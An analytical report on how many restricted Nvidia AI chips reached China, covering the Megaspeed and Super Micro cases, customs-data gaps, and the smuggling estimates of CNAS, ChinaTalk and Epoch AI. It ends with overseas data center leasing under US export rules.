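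The timing also makes the listing weaker evidence than it looks. According to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters story, it followed public complaints from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the Commerce Department had not yet acted. The department had opened an investigation in 2024, and it had added no companies to the list since October 2025, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about its conduct, and the department may have listed Megaspeed as much because of publicity as because of new findings.

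Much of that publicity concerned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him on the day of the blacklisting. China has called the spying accusation groundless, and Singapore says it did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage. The episode is not evidence of where the chips are, but Reuters tied it to the chip inquiry because it raised the question of whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's investigation, which Democratic lawmakers are now examining.

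Alice Huang controlled Megaspeed until late 2023 and then transferred it to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips outside China to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, it could have broken the rules simply by buying the chips, even if none ever left Malaysia.

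Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle much of the dispute, but only if auditors switch the servers on, read the serial numbers stored in the chips and compare them with the manufacturers' sales records. Counting machines and reading labels would not be enough, because prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case moved real labels onto replicas.

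### Alibaba's prepayment

Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed suggest another use for the chips. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. In return, Apex took some of their assets as security. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

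If Alibaba was renting these chips outside China, this was offshore rental rather than smuggling. Alibaba could have trained models on them without bringing any into China, and the arrangement would explain how a young company could afford so much hardware. A creditor with a claim on billions of dollars' worth of servers also has a reason to make sure they exist. That is some evidence that most of them did not disappear, but only if the creditor inspected them. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will contest the listing by all legal means.

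This is compatible with prosecutors' allegation that Megaspeed's servers went to China, because a company can rent out most of its chips and smuggle some of the rest. But any estimate of total Chinese compute has to count each Megaspeed chip only once. Counting all 136,000 as rented and 50,000 of them again as smuggled would inflate the total by more than a third of the company's imports.

### Dealers inside China

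Diverted chips are easier to spot once they reach China because dealers there have little need to hide. US export law applies to the chip itself, so it can cover a resale between two Chinese companies. But American agents cannot arrest a dealer in Shenzhen, and the dealer may have no American assets to seize. The Financial Times cited lawyers who said the trade was legal in China as long as the importer had paid the border taxes.

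In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them, and many said they received dozens of chips a month. If all 70 had sold 50 a month, the total would have been about 42,000 a year. This estimate is very loose, because several dealers may have been advertising the same chips and some may have had none.

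The following month, people from 11 companies told The New York Times that they sold or transported banned Nvidia chips. One vendor described a single delivery from Hong Kong of servers with more than 2,000 chips, for $103 million. The two newspapers found many small sellers and at least one large one. A dealer who sells a few dozen chips a month would need years to match that delivery, so the number of vendors is a poor guide to volume.

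A year later, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved to estimate that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The B200 was the most popular chip. A rack of eight cost up to about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about 2,000 racks, or roughly 41,000 H100e.

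The indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in the same three months. With dealers' markups, those servers alone could account for well over half of the sales that the Financial Times counted. Either the newspaper's reporters found only part of the market, or one scheme supplied most of it that spring. The first seems more likely, since the reporters depended on the contracts and contacts they could find.

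Multiplying the $1 billion by four would not give a reliable annual figure, because the period began just as Chinese companies lost access to the best chip they could buy legally, which probably raised demand for smuggled ones. Some contracts may also have covered sales between dealers, which would count the same server twice. But the dealers' contracts would not include purchases that private buyers made directly from overseas brokers.

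### What public tenders can show

Chinese universities, government bodies and military units publish notices of many of their purchases, and some name Nvidia chips. C4ADS says it reviewed more than 100,000 such documents for the New York Times investigation. Some of the buyers were already on the US blacklist for supporting China's military. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced the purchases through a network of 374 companies. The records included A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off military buyers.

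In more recent, narrower work, C4ADS examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip. The chips were often a small part of a much larger contract for equipment from many suppliers, which makes them harder for US regulators to notice. Many of the sellers were regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

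C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes varied purchases, including some by buyers who were plainly not assembling a cluster for a leading language model. A state telecommunications research institute bought four A100s for a management platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. A contract for a medical AI platform at Peking University included restricted networking equipment.

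A tender also can't show when a chip entered China. Companies could once legally sell A100s and A800s there, so a dealer might have been selling old stock. Purchases of H100s are much better evidence of smuggling because Nvidia never had general permission to sell them in China.

The example training run would take more than eight years on fifty-six H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. A larger gap is that private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek do not have to publish their purchases, so the tenders would look much the same whether those companies bought no smuggled chips or a hundred thousand.

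### Comparing two countries' customs records

Customs data can capture private purchases too. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Economists compare the two records, a method called mirror statistics, to look for smuggling and tax evasion. If China records far more imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records exports to China, someone may have hidden the goods' destination or contents when they left Malaysia.

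The method suits AI chips unusually well because the people involved have a reason to deceive only the exporting country. An exporter in Malaysia risks trouble by declaring a server's true destination, especially since Washington began pressing for closer monitoring. But the Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law and needs proper customs papers to resell the server openly.

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade data on servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI describes the $3.2 billion difference as "consistent with" smuggling through Malaysia, though other things could produce the same difference.

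The number of chips this represents depends on their price. The $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case would contain about 141,000 H100e if they were B200 servers costing around $355,000 each. At that ratio, $3.2 billion comes to about 180,000 H100e, or closer to 130,000 at the higher prices assumed in the previous section. Either figure would be more than a quarter of China's earlier legal purchases from foreign makers.

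Malaysia received enough servers to supply such a trade. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, compared with $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. At the March 2025 rate, the $3.2 billion difference equals less than two months of deliveries. Malaysia's data center boom is enough to explain most of these imports, but the volume is so large that diverting a small share could still move a lot of chips.

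### Innocent explanations for the $3.2 billion

Differences in valuation can explain very little of the gap. Countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. Even if these added 10%, which would be a lot for such expensive goods, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become only $0.66 billion. Shipping delays push some shipments into the next year's data, but they can't make one country's two-year total six times the other's.

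Indirect trade is a much better explanation. Exporting countries usually record the last destination they know of, while importing countries usually record where the goods originated. The two records can then disagree even if everyone tells the truth:

| Shipment | What Malaysia records | What China records |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian factory sends servers straight to China | Server exports to China | Server imports from Malaysia |
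| A Malaysian factory sells servers through Hong Kong | Server exports to Hong Kong | Server imports from Malaysia |
| An exporter declares servers as other goods | Exports of other goods | Server imports from Malaysia |
| Taiwanese servers pass through a Malaysian port | Possibly nothing | Server imports from Taiwan, or from Malaysia if the importer names it as the origin |

The difference in the second row could come entirely from lawful trade. It would be enough if Malaysian factories had built less than a fifth of China's $18 billion worth of legally imported H20s into servers and sold them through Hong Kong. Ordinary servers without AI chips could add to it. Monthly figures could test this explanation, because a difference that came from H20 servers should have shrunk sharply once H20 sales stopped.

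The fourth row is a problem for the smuggling explanation. Most of the servers in the American cases were made in the United States or Taiwan. If their Chinese importers had declared the origin truthfully, China would have recorded them as American or Taiwanese. They would appear as imports from Malaysia only if the importers declared Malaysia as the origin, perhaps because earlier paperwork already listed it.

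Misclassification can be innocent, since customs codes for computers, parts and circuit boards overlap and two officials may reasonably choose different ones. It can also be criminal, and prosecutors have described smugglers who listed AI hardware as more ordinary goods. In either case, Malaysian data should show unusually high exports of some other product to China, with no matching Chinese imports. Finding that product would show that the servers travelled directly, but not why the exporter chose the wrong code.

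Shipment weights would also help. An H100 server at the 2023 price of about $230,000 is worth nearly $1,800 a kilogram, far more than an ordinary office or storage server. A high value per kilogram in China's import records would show that the machines contained AI chips, but distinguishing lawful H20s from smuggled H200s would require more information about prices.

Smuggling probably accounts for a substantial part of the difference, since Malaysia appears often in the criminal cases and the Chinese side has little reason to invent imports. But 180,000 H100e is better read as an upper figure for this part of the trade than as a best estimate, because it counts every dollar of the difference as spending on smuggled AI servers. Total smuggling could be higher, since the figure excludes chips that entered through other countries or that couriers carried past Chinese customs.

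### Shipments that name the chips

Detailed trade records avoid some of these problems because they list individual shipments with a description of the goods. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip H100 server. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, had earlier found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Etron Vietnam, and then to Suzhou Etron Technologies.

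These records identify the product, sender and recipient, so they are much stronger evidence about any one shipment than a difference between national totals, but they are weak evidence about volume. At the prices used above, C4ADS's 50 shipments contained perhaps 500 to 800 H100e, worth less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion difference. The larger schemes in the court papers used false labels and vague descriptions, which a search for chip names would miss.

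Adding the customs difference to the dealers' sales or to Megaspeed's 50,000 chips could count the same servers more than once. A server that a front company bought in Malaysia, shipped to China and sold through a dealer in 2025 could appear in all of these figures and in an indictment. An estimate of the national total has to account for the overlap among these sources and for the chips missing from all of them.

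## Statistical estimates of the smuggled total

Three groups have built statistical models to estimate the national total from public cases and press reports. One group's central estimate is about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The other two central estimates are 452,000 and 660,000 H100e for everything smuggled through the end of 2025.

### Estimating what people hide

One way to estimate the smuggled total is to divide the number of known smuggled chips by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that appears in public cases or press reports. If investigators know of 100,000 chips and the detection rate is 25%, the total is 400,000. Another way is to multiply the number of sellers by the average number of chips each one sells. Nobody knows the inputs to either calculation, so modellers give each input a range.

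ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn those ranges into a range for the answer. A computer picks a random value for each input, with likelier values coming up more often, then multiplies the values and records the result. ChinaTalk repeated this 200,000 times, with new random values each time. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the span that holds the central 90% of results.

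If China has 38 to 150 dealers and each sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, the total is between about 8,000 and 1.8 million chips. Random draws from the two ranges seldom land on both low ends or both high ends, so most totals fall well inside those limits. With ranges this wide, modellers usually use the geometric mean as the midpoint. For sales per dealer, this is about 1,565 chips, which is 7.7 times the low end and the high end divided by 7.7. The same method gives about 75 dealers, for a total of about 118,000 chips a year.

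The simulation only calculates what the modeller's guesses imply together and adds no information about smuggling. Testing one of these models therefore mostly means testing its inputs.

### 140,000 chips in 2024

The dealer figures in that example come from the earliest of the three models, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper estimates how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Grunewald and Fist started from The Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 dealers, which roughly matched their own search of Chinese marketplaces, and allowed for half or double that number.

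Their figure for sales per dealer is much less reliable. The bottom of their range was about 200 chips a year, the average suggested by the news reports they collected. They went higher because journalists had also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. But 75 dealers selling 200 chips each would sell only 15,000 a year, and the three large orders would bring that to about 24,000. Most of the 140,000 therefore consists of sales that no journalist had described.

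Grunewald and Fist also modelled a route through cloud companies that run real data centers and divert some of the chips they buy. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Middle values give about 65,000 diverted chips. They put the chance that this route operated alongside the dealers in 2024 at only 20%, and assigned another 5% to the possibility that their whole framework was wrong. Later allegations make the 20% look low, because the two largest suspected sources of smuggled chips, Megaspeed and Company-1 in the Super Micro case, both bought in bulk as companies on this route would.

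The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval from roughly 17,000 to 772,000, a 45-fold range.

As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites in late 2024 and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock had about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies a total of about 98,000 chips. That is the right order of magnitude, but only some sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and the total reflects stock on one date rather than a year's sales.

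The estimate could also be too high. Grunewald and Fist say they probably underestimated the difficulties of smuggling because they concentrated on how it could succeed. Their estimates have also changed a lot. In October 2023, they gave even odds that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. After a year of press reports, their median was eleven times as high.

### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

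In spring 2026, ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the estimate to 2025. He kept the figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025, he ran a new simulation that included Blackwell chips, the H20 restrictions and the $1 billion in dealers' sales that the Financial Times had reported. The median result was 312,000 H100e, which brings the total for the two years to 452,000.

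The 2025 median was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Super Micro case in March 2026. ChinaTalk then raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose by 30%. Some increase was reasonable, since the case was new evidence that smugglers could move servers in bulk. But the 240,000 was supposed to include undiscovered smuggling, so discovering some of it should mainly have raised the estimated detection rate. The size of the increase suggests that the earlier inputs didn't adequately account for schemes on this scale.

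ChinaTalk's interval for the total, 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, matches the sum of the two years' low ends and the sum of their high ends. Adding the ends would be right only if a very low figure for 2024 always went with a very low one for 2025. Epoch AI combined the same two estimates by simulation, counting chips rather than H100e, and got an interval of 191,000 to about 1 million. Adding the ends would have given a wider interval of 140,000 to 1.16 million.

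ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 alone, 176,000 to 565,000, is probably too narrow. The top is only about three times the bottom, and nobody had good enough data on 2025 to justify reducing the uncertainty from a factor of 45 to a factor of three.

### Epoch AI's estimate from diverted chips

Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore made one estimate of the total from diversion and another from resale, then combined them.

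Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases totaling 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed, then allowed for the possibility that some of the chips may not have reached China, some of the reports may be wrong, and most smuggling may never have come to light.

For the Super Micro case, Epoch AI assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. It set the lower figure well above the $510 million that prosecutors expressly trace there because the indictment alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction were diverted. For Megaspeed, where the evidence was press reporting, it assumed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips in question went to China. It also cut the whole list by about 20% to account for inaccurate reports, and put the detection rate at about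 25%.

The table shows the calculation with middle values, in H100e. The second step applies no discount to the ten smaller cases, because Epoch AI does not give a separate discount for each.

| Step | Super Micro | Megaspeed | Ten other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged | 141,000 | 111,000 | 30,000 | 282,000 |
| After doubts about each case | 106,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 191,000 |
| After 20% off for inaccurate reports | 85,000 | 44,000 | 24,000 | 153,000 |
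| Divided by 25% detection | 340,000 | 176,000 | 96,000 | 612,000 |

Epoch AI's published median for this side is lower, at about 530,000. Its simulation draws each input from a distribution that may not be centred on the middle value used here. The 13% difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the detection rate.

The same 153,000 H100e would imply a total of 1.53 million if investigators and journalists had found 10% of smuggled chips, and 191,000 if they had found 80%. Epoch AI's published 90% interval for diversion is almost the same range, 180,000 to 1.6 million. So nearly all of the stated uncertainty comes from the share of smuggled chips that was found, which no one has measured.

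Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% (median 25%) in its main text, but as 10% to 60% (median 24.5%) in a note. The difference hardly affects the central estimate, but using 60% as the upper limit would raise the low end of the calculation from 191,000 to 255,000.

### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers both more similar to chip smuggling than the drug trade is, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. For example, investigators who obtain a server maker's order book can count two years of sales, far more than customs officers learn from seizing one parcel of drugs.

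That is a good argument for a higher rate than in drug smuggling, but it doesn't establish 25%. Nobody can audit a random sample of AI chips, the way a tax authority can audit a random sample of taxpayers to see how much its ordinary enforcement misses. The rate also depends heavily on how people search. C4ADS (2026) looked for chip names in trade records and found $13.4 million in diverted shipments. At the Super Micro case's average of about $31,000 a chip, that is around 0.1% of the chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in.

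Another weakness is that Epoch AI applies a single detection rate to schemes of very different sizes. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the H100e on its list. Dividing their volume by 25% implies that three times as much went unnoticed. A scheme worth billions of dollars should be easier to discover than one worth a few million, because it involves more staff, audits and warehouses.

If large schemes were discovered half the time and small ones a tenth of the time, the discounted list would imply about 500,000 H100e, nearly half of it from small smugglers. Those rates are invented for illustration. They suggest that Epoch AI's total could still be right despite this objection, but that the split between large and small smugglers would be different.

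Dividing the 153,000 H100e of credible allegations by each estimated total gives an implied detection rate of 34% for ChinaTalk's total and 23% for Epoch AI's blended total. Both are close to the rates for tax evasion and fraud, so the analogies can't show which total is better.

### The estimate from resale, and the blend

Epoch AI estimated resale using Grunewald and Fist's dealer model. It kept their range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists reported less on the number of dealers. It also kept their figures for sales per dealer, except during the H20 restrictions from April to July 2025, when it allowed for much larger dealers because the Financial Times had described one, Gate of the Era, that reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

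Epoch AI assumed that dealers' sales partly rise and fall together, so it modeled a shock that affects the whole market and separate variation for each dealer. Treating every dealer's sales as independent would have made the total look far too certain, because high sales by some dealers would offset low sales by others, while assuming that all dealers sold the same amount would have made the total vary too widely.

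Some buyers also import chips themselves, without a dealer. Epoch AI guessed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers or brokers, with a range of 57% to 96%, and scaled up the total to include the rest. With the middle values used earlier, this raises the 2024 estimate from 118,000 chips to 144,000. In the simulation, a few very large dealers can push the figure higher.

The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI could individually list sales of only about 53,000 H100e, most of them from the Financial Times report. Epoch AI was right to give diversion more weight, because the resale estimate is about thirteen times the listed sales, while the diversion estimate is about twice the amount alleged.

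It combined the two sides by averaging random draws from each, which raises the median and narrows the interval. Suppose, for example, that each side is equally likely to give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million, so the median of each is 600,000. The median of the nine possible averages is 1,050,000, because a single high draw pulls up the average. The interval narrows because an average of 300,000 requires both draws to be that low, which reduces its chance from one in three to one in nine.

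Similarly, the blended median in Epoch AI's model is about 660,000, which is above the 615,000 midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000 even though the blend favours the lower side. The interval narrowed to between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent, but the sides share some of their evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear on the resale side because they came from the same press reports. Those five account for only about 3% of the diversion total, so a larger concern is that the Financial Times and the Super Micro prosecutors may have been describing the same servers. Epoch AI notes that Super Micro machines appeared repeatedly in the newspaper's account of dealers.

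Epoch AI averages the two estimates rather than adding them, so this overlap doesn't count any chips twice, but it does make their agreement weaker evidence. If Epoch AI had treated them as rival estimates and drawn each sample from one or the other, the interval would have stayed at roughly 200,000 to 2 million, with a median between 530,000 and 700,000.

Epoch AI also writes that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e, but its diversion estimate doesn't support a claim that strong. If that estimate is lognormal below its median, the published figures imply a nearly one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

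### Why the totals differ

The table compares the models by year. Ranges are 90% intervals, in thousands, and most figures come from Epoch AI's comparison. ChinaTalk did not estimate 2024 separately, so its totals include the earlier CNAS estimate for that year.

| Thousands | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136 (17–772) | | 169 (66–440) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
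| Chips, both years | | 378 (191–1,012) | 466 (211–1,086) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103 (13–599) | 140 | 159 (64–419) |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| H100e, total | | 452 (194–1,345) | 663 (294–1,593) |

Epoch AI estimates more smuggled chips than CNAS in both years and assumes a more powerful mix. For 2024, it assumes about 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS model, where most of the rest were A100s, each equivalent to a third of an H100. ChinaTalk did not adjust for the A100s when it counted 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. With Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figures, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e.

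For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, because the Financial Times found the B200 widely available and most of the chips in question at Megaspeed seem to have been Blackwells. Its smuggled chips average 1.7 H100e each, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's model. More than half of the gap between the two models for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count, and the rest comes from its assumption of better chips.

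The three models are far from independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS dealer model for half of its work. If Grunewald and Fist were badly wrong about how much dealers sell, all three totals would be off in the same direction. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses separate data and reports a gap in Malaysian customs figures. That gap converts to at most about 180,000 H100e, which would fit a total of 660,000 if Malaysia were one of several routes, but would also fit a total less than half that size.

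Epoch AI estimates that even the highest of these medians, its own 660,000 H100e, is only about 3% of the global stock. This is consistent with its view three weeks before it published the model, when *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) described smuggling as unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American cloud companies.

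### When the chips arrived

In Epoch AI's model, about three quarters of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025. Based on the model's quarterly weights for 2024, about 65,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the middle of that year and about 160,000 by the end. A developer that finished training a model in December 2024 could have used at most a quarter of the smuggled stock that existed a year later, and would have shared it with every other buyer in the country.

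The quarterly figures are rougher than the annual ones. Epoch AI had no data on when in 2024 most of the chips crossed the border, so it divided the year's total among the quarters in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier. Servers also take time to install after they arrive.

The models estimate how many smuggled chips arrived, not how many work. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that had burned out, and no one has published figures on how often engineers outside Nvidia manage to repair smuggled hardware.

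### After the Megaspeed affair

The news about Megaspeed in late 2026 has not led to a published revision of these totals. In late November, Epoch AI's list of its work on the geopolitics of AI still showed the April estimate with the same median.

The largest open question is what happened to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) also describes an audit that could not find the other 50,000. If that is right, the chips were absent from the sites Nvidia visited. Some other press accounts, however, describe Nvidia's count as only a tally of sales.

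Jensen Huang has since said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. If so, Megaspeed should add nothing to Epoch AI's list, and the worked calculation falls from 612,000 to about 435,000 H100e. If all 50,000 of its chips went to China, the result rises to about 790,000. The result varies by some 350,000 H100e depending on where Megaspeed's chips went, because the calculation multiplies every chip on the list by four to account for the detection rate.

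Grunewald cites a report in The Information about Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed chief executive. Two unnamed people who know her said she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China. If the mix of chips was the same as in the Super Micro case, that would be about 420,000 H100e, far more than all 12 of Epoch AI's cases combined. The claim is unproven, and nobody has said how far it overlaps with Megaspeed's known purchases.

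If the claim proved true, adding those chips to the list should also raise the detection rate above 25%. Dividing by 25% again would give nearly 2 million H100e, which would be too high. Epoch AI chose 25% in April 2026 on the assumption that three quarters of smuggling was still undiscovered. If that was right, more cases from 2024 and 2025 should come to light. The detection rate should also rise with the $300 million case that prosecutors in California announced in October 2026, if its shipments date from those years.

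In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Super Micro's Company-1 as separate companies with different suppliers. They still appear to be separate, and Grunewald identifies Company-1's role with OBON, a Bangkok firm. But in the indictment of December 8, 2026, prosecutors allege that some of the same people also diverted Super Micro servers for Megaspeed, as Oreskovic and CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* report. This makes it more likely that Megaspeed did some smuggling. It does not show that the 50,000 chips on Epoch AI's list went to China, since the charges concern other orders, which may not be on the list.

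Nvidia, by contrast, called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips are only a few percent of Nvidia's worldwide sales, but they make up a much larger share of the chips China has.

The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm whose commercial model tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, excluding the versions Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, repeated the figure in December. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted it to as many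 as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt each.

A complete server uses more than that. H100 servers use about 1.25 kilowatts a chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. B200 servers use about 1.8 kilowatts a chip, so the same power would run about 830,000 B200s, or 2.1 million H100e. Both figures are far above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis was writing more than ten months after Epoch AI's cutoff. If smuggling had continued at the pace Epoch AI estimates for 2025, Epoch AI's median would have grown to about 1.1 million H100e by mid-November 2026, close to the lower figure.

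## Leases of overseas data centers and the law on them

Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China. A company can rent servers in Malaysia, send its data and software there, train a model and bring it home. Renting servers this way was generally lawful until November 2026. Investigators therefore had little to prosecute, and most of the public evidence comes from newspapers and providers' disclosures.

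### How a rental works

A cloud provider outside China buys the servers, installs them in a data center and owns them throughout the lease. It may own the building or lease space and power from a property company. The Chinese customer pays to use the chips, often for several years and often for a whole cluster, which is a group of servers with connections fast enough to work on one model together. The provider can borrow against the signed contract to buy the hardware, so the cluster may exist only because the Chinese customer committed to renting it. Some customers also pay in advance, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex reportedly did with Megaspeed.

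A subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia often signs the lease. This can be for ordinary reasons, such as tax or a provider's preference for a local customer, but it also keeps the parent's name off the contract. A supplier or journalist who sees only the subsidiary's name may not realize who is using the chips.

Engineers in China can run the cluster over the internet, but the training data must first be sent abroad. The 10 trillion tokens in the first section's example are about 40 terabytes of text, at roughly four bytes a token, and a connection of one gigabit a second would transfer them in less than four days. The weights of the finished model, which are the trained values of its parameters, take up only about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. The same connection would transfer them in under half an hour. Once the weights are in China, the developer can run the model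 on whatever chips it has there, including H20s.

Some companies have carried training data overseas by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 80 terabytes of it on hard drives. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers planned to train a model on them and take it back to China. Sending 80 terabytes at one gigabit a second would have taken only about a week, so the company probably flew the data out to avoid slow or closely watched connections from China.

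If each of those servers held eight H100s, the company had 2,400 chips and could have completed the example training run in about 72 days. That run would not produce a leading model by late-2026 standards, but 2,400 H100s is a lot of compute for a company whose name never became public.

Chinese law also limits what data developers can send abroad. They can export public web text fairly easily, but they must meet official conditions before exporting large amounts of personal data. Training that relies on Chinese users' conversations may therefore have to stay in China, even if the developer does the rest of the work in Malaysia.

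### Why renting was lawful

US export rules apply to hardware, software and technology. They require a licence to export a controlled item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. A customer who logs in to a server in Johor from Shanghai does none of these things, because the server does not move and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

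The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, took this view long before it restricted AI chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, traces it to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export rules. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. The opinion still applied when clusters of 36,000 chips appeared, though officials had not been thinking about clusters of that size when they issued it.

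The opinion did not protect every arrangement, and who owned the chips mattered a great deal. The 2023 rules required a licence for buyers with a Chinese ultimate parent, so ByteDance could rent a Malaysian company's H100s but needed a licence to buy its own and install them in Malaysia.

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Americans might need a licence for any support or service that they knew could help train AI models for Chinese-headquartered parties. The warning built on older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so it did not make ordinary commercial rental an offence, but it gave American staff and suppliers a reason to ask what a tenant was training.

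Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) advised operators that only house their tenants' servers to stop assuming that export controls didn't concern them. The controls follow the hardware for as long as it exists, so a foreign operator could be liable if a tenant or subtenant brought restricted chips or a sanctioned user into its building.

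### Reported leases in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia

The largest reported arrangement with a known chip count is ByteDance's. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani, a Southeast Asian cloud provider, on a plan to use about 500 Nvidia racks in Malaysia. Each rack holds 72 B200s, for a total of about 36,000 chips, or about 90,000 H100e. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion. If the chips worked together as efficiently as those in a smaller cluster, they could complete the example training run in about two days.

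ByteDance also uses data centers that the American cloud company Oracle operates in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as a major customer there, but neither ByteDance nor Oracle has published the number of chips involved. Chinese developers have thus rented capacity from American companies as well as from little-known regional ones.

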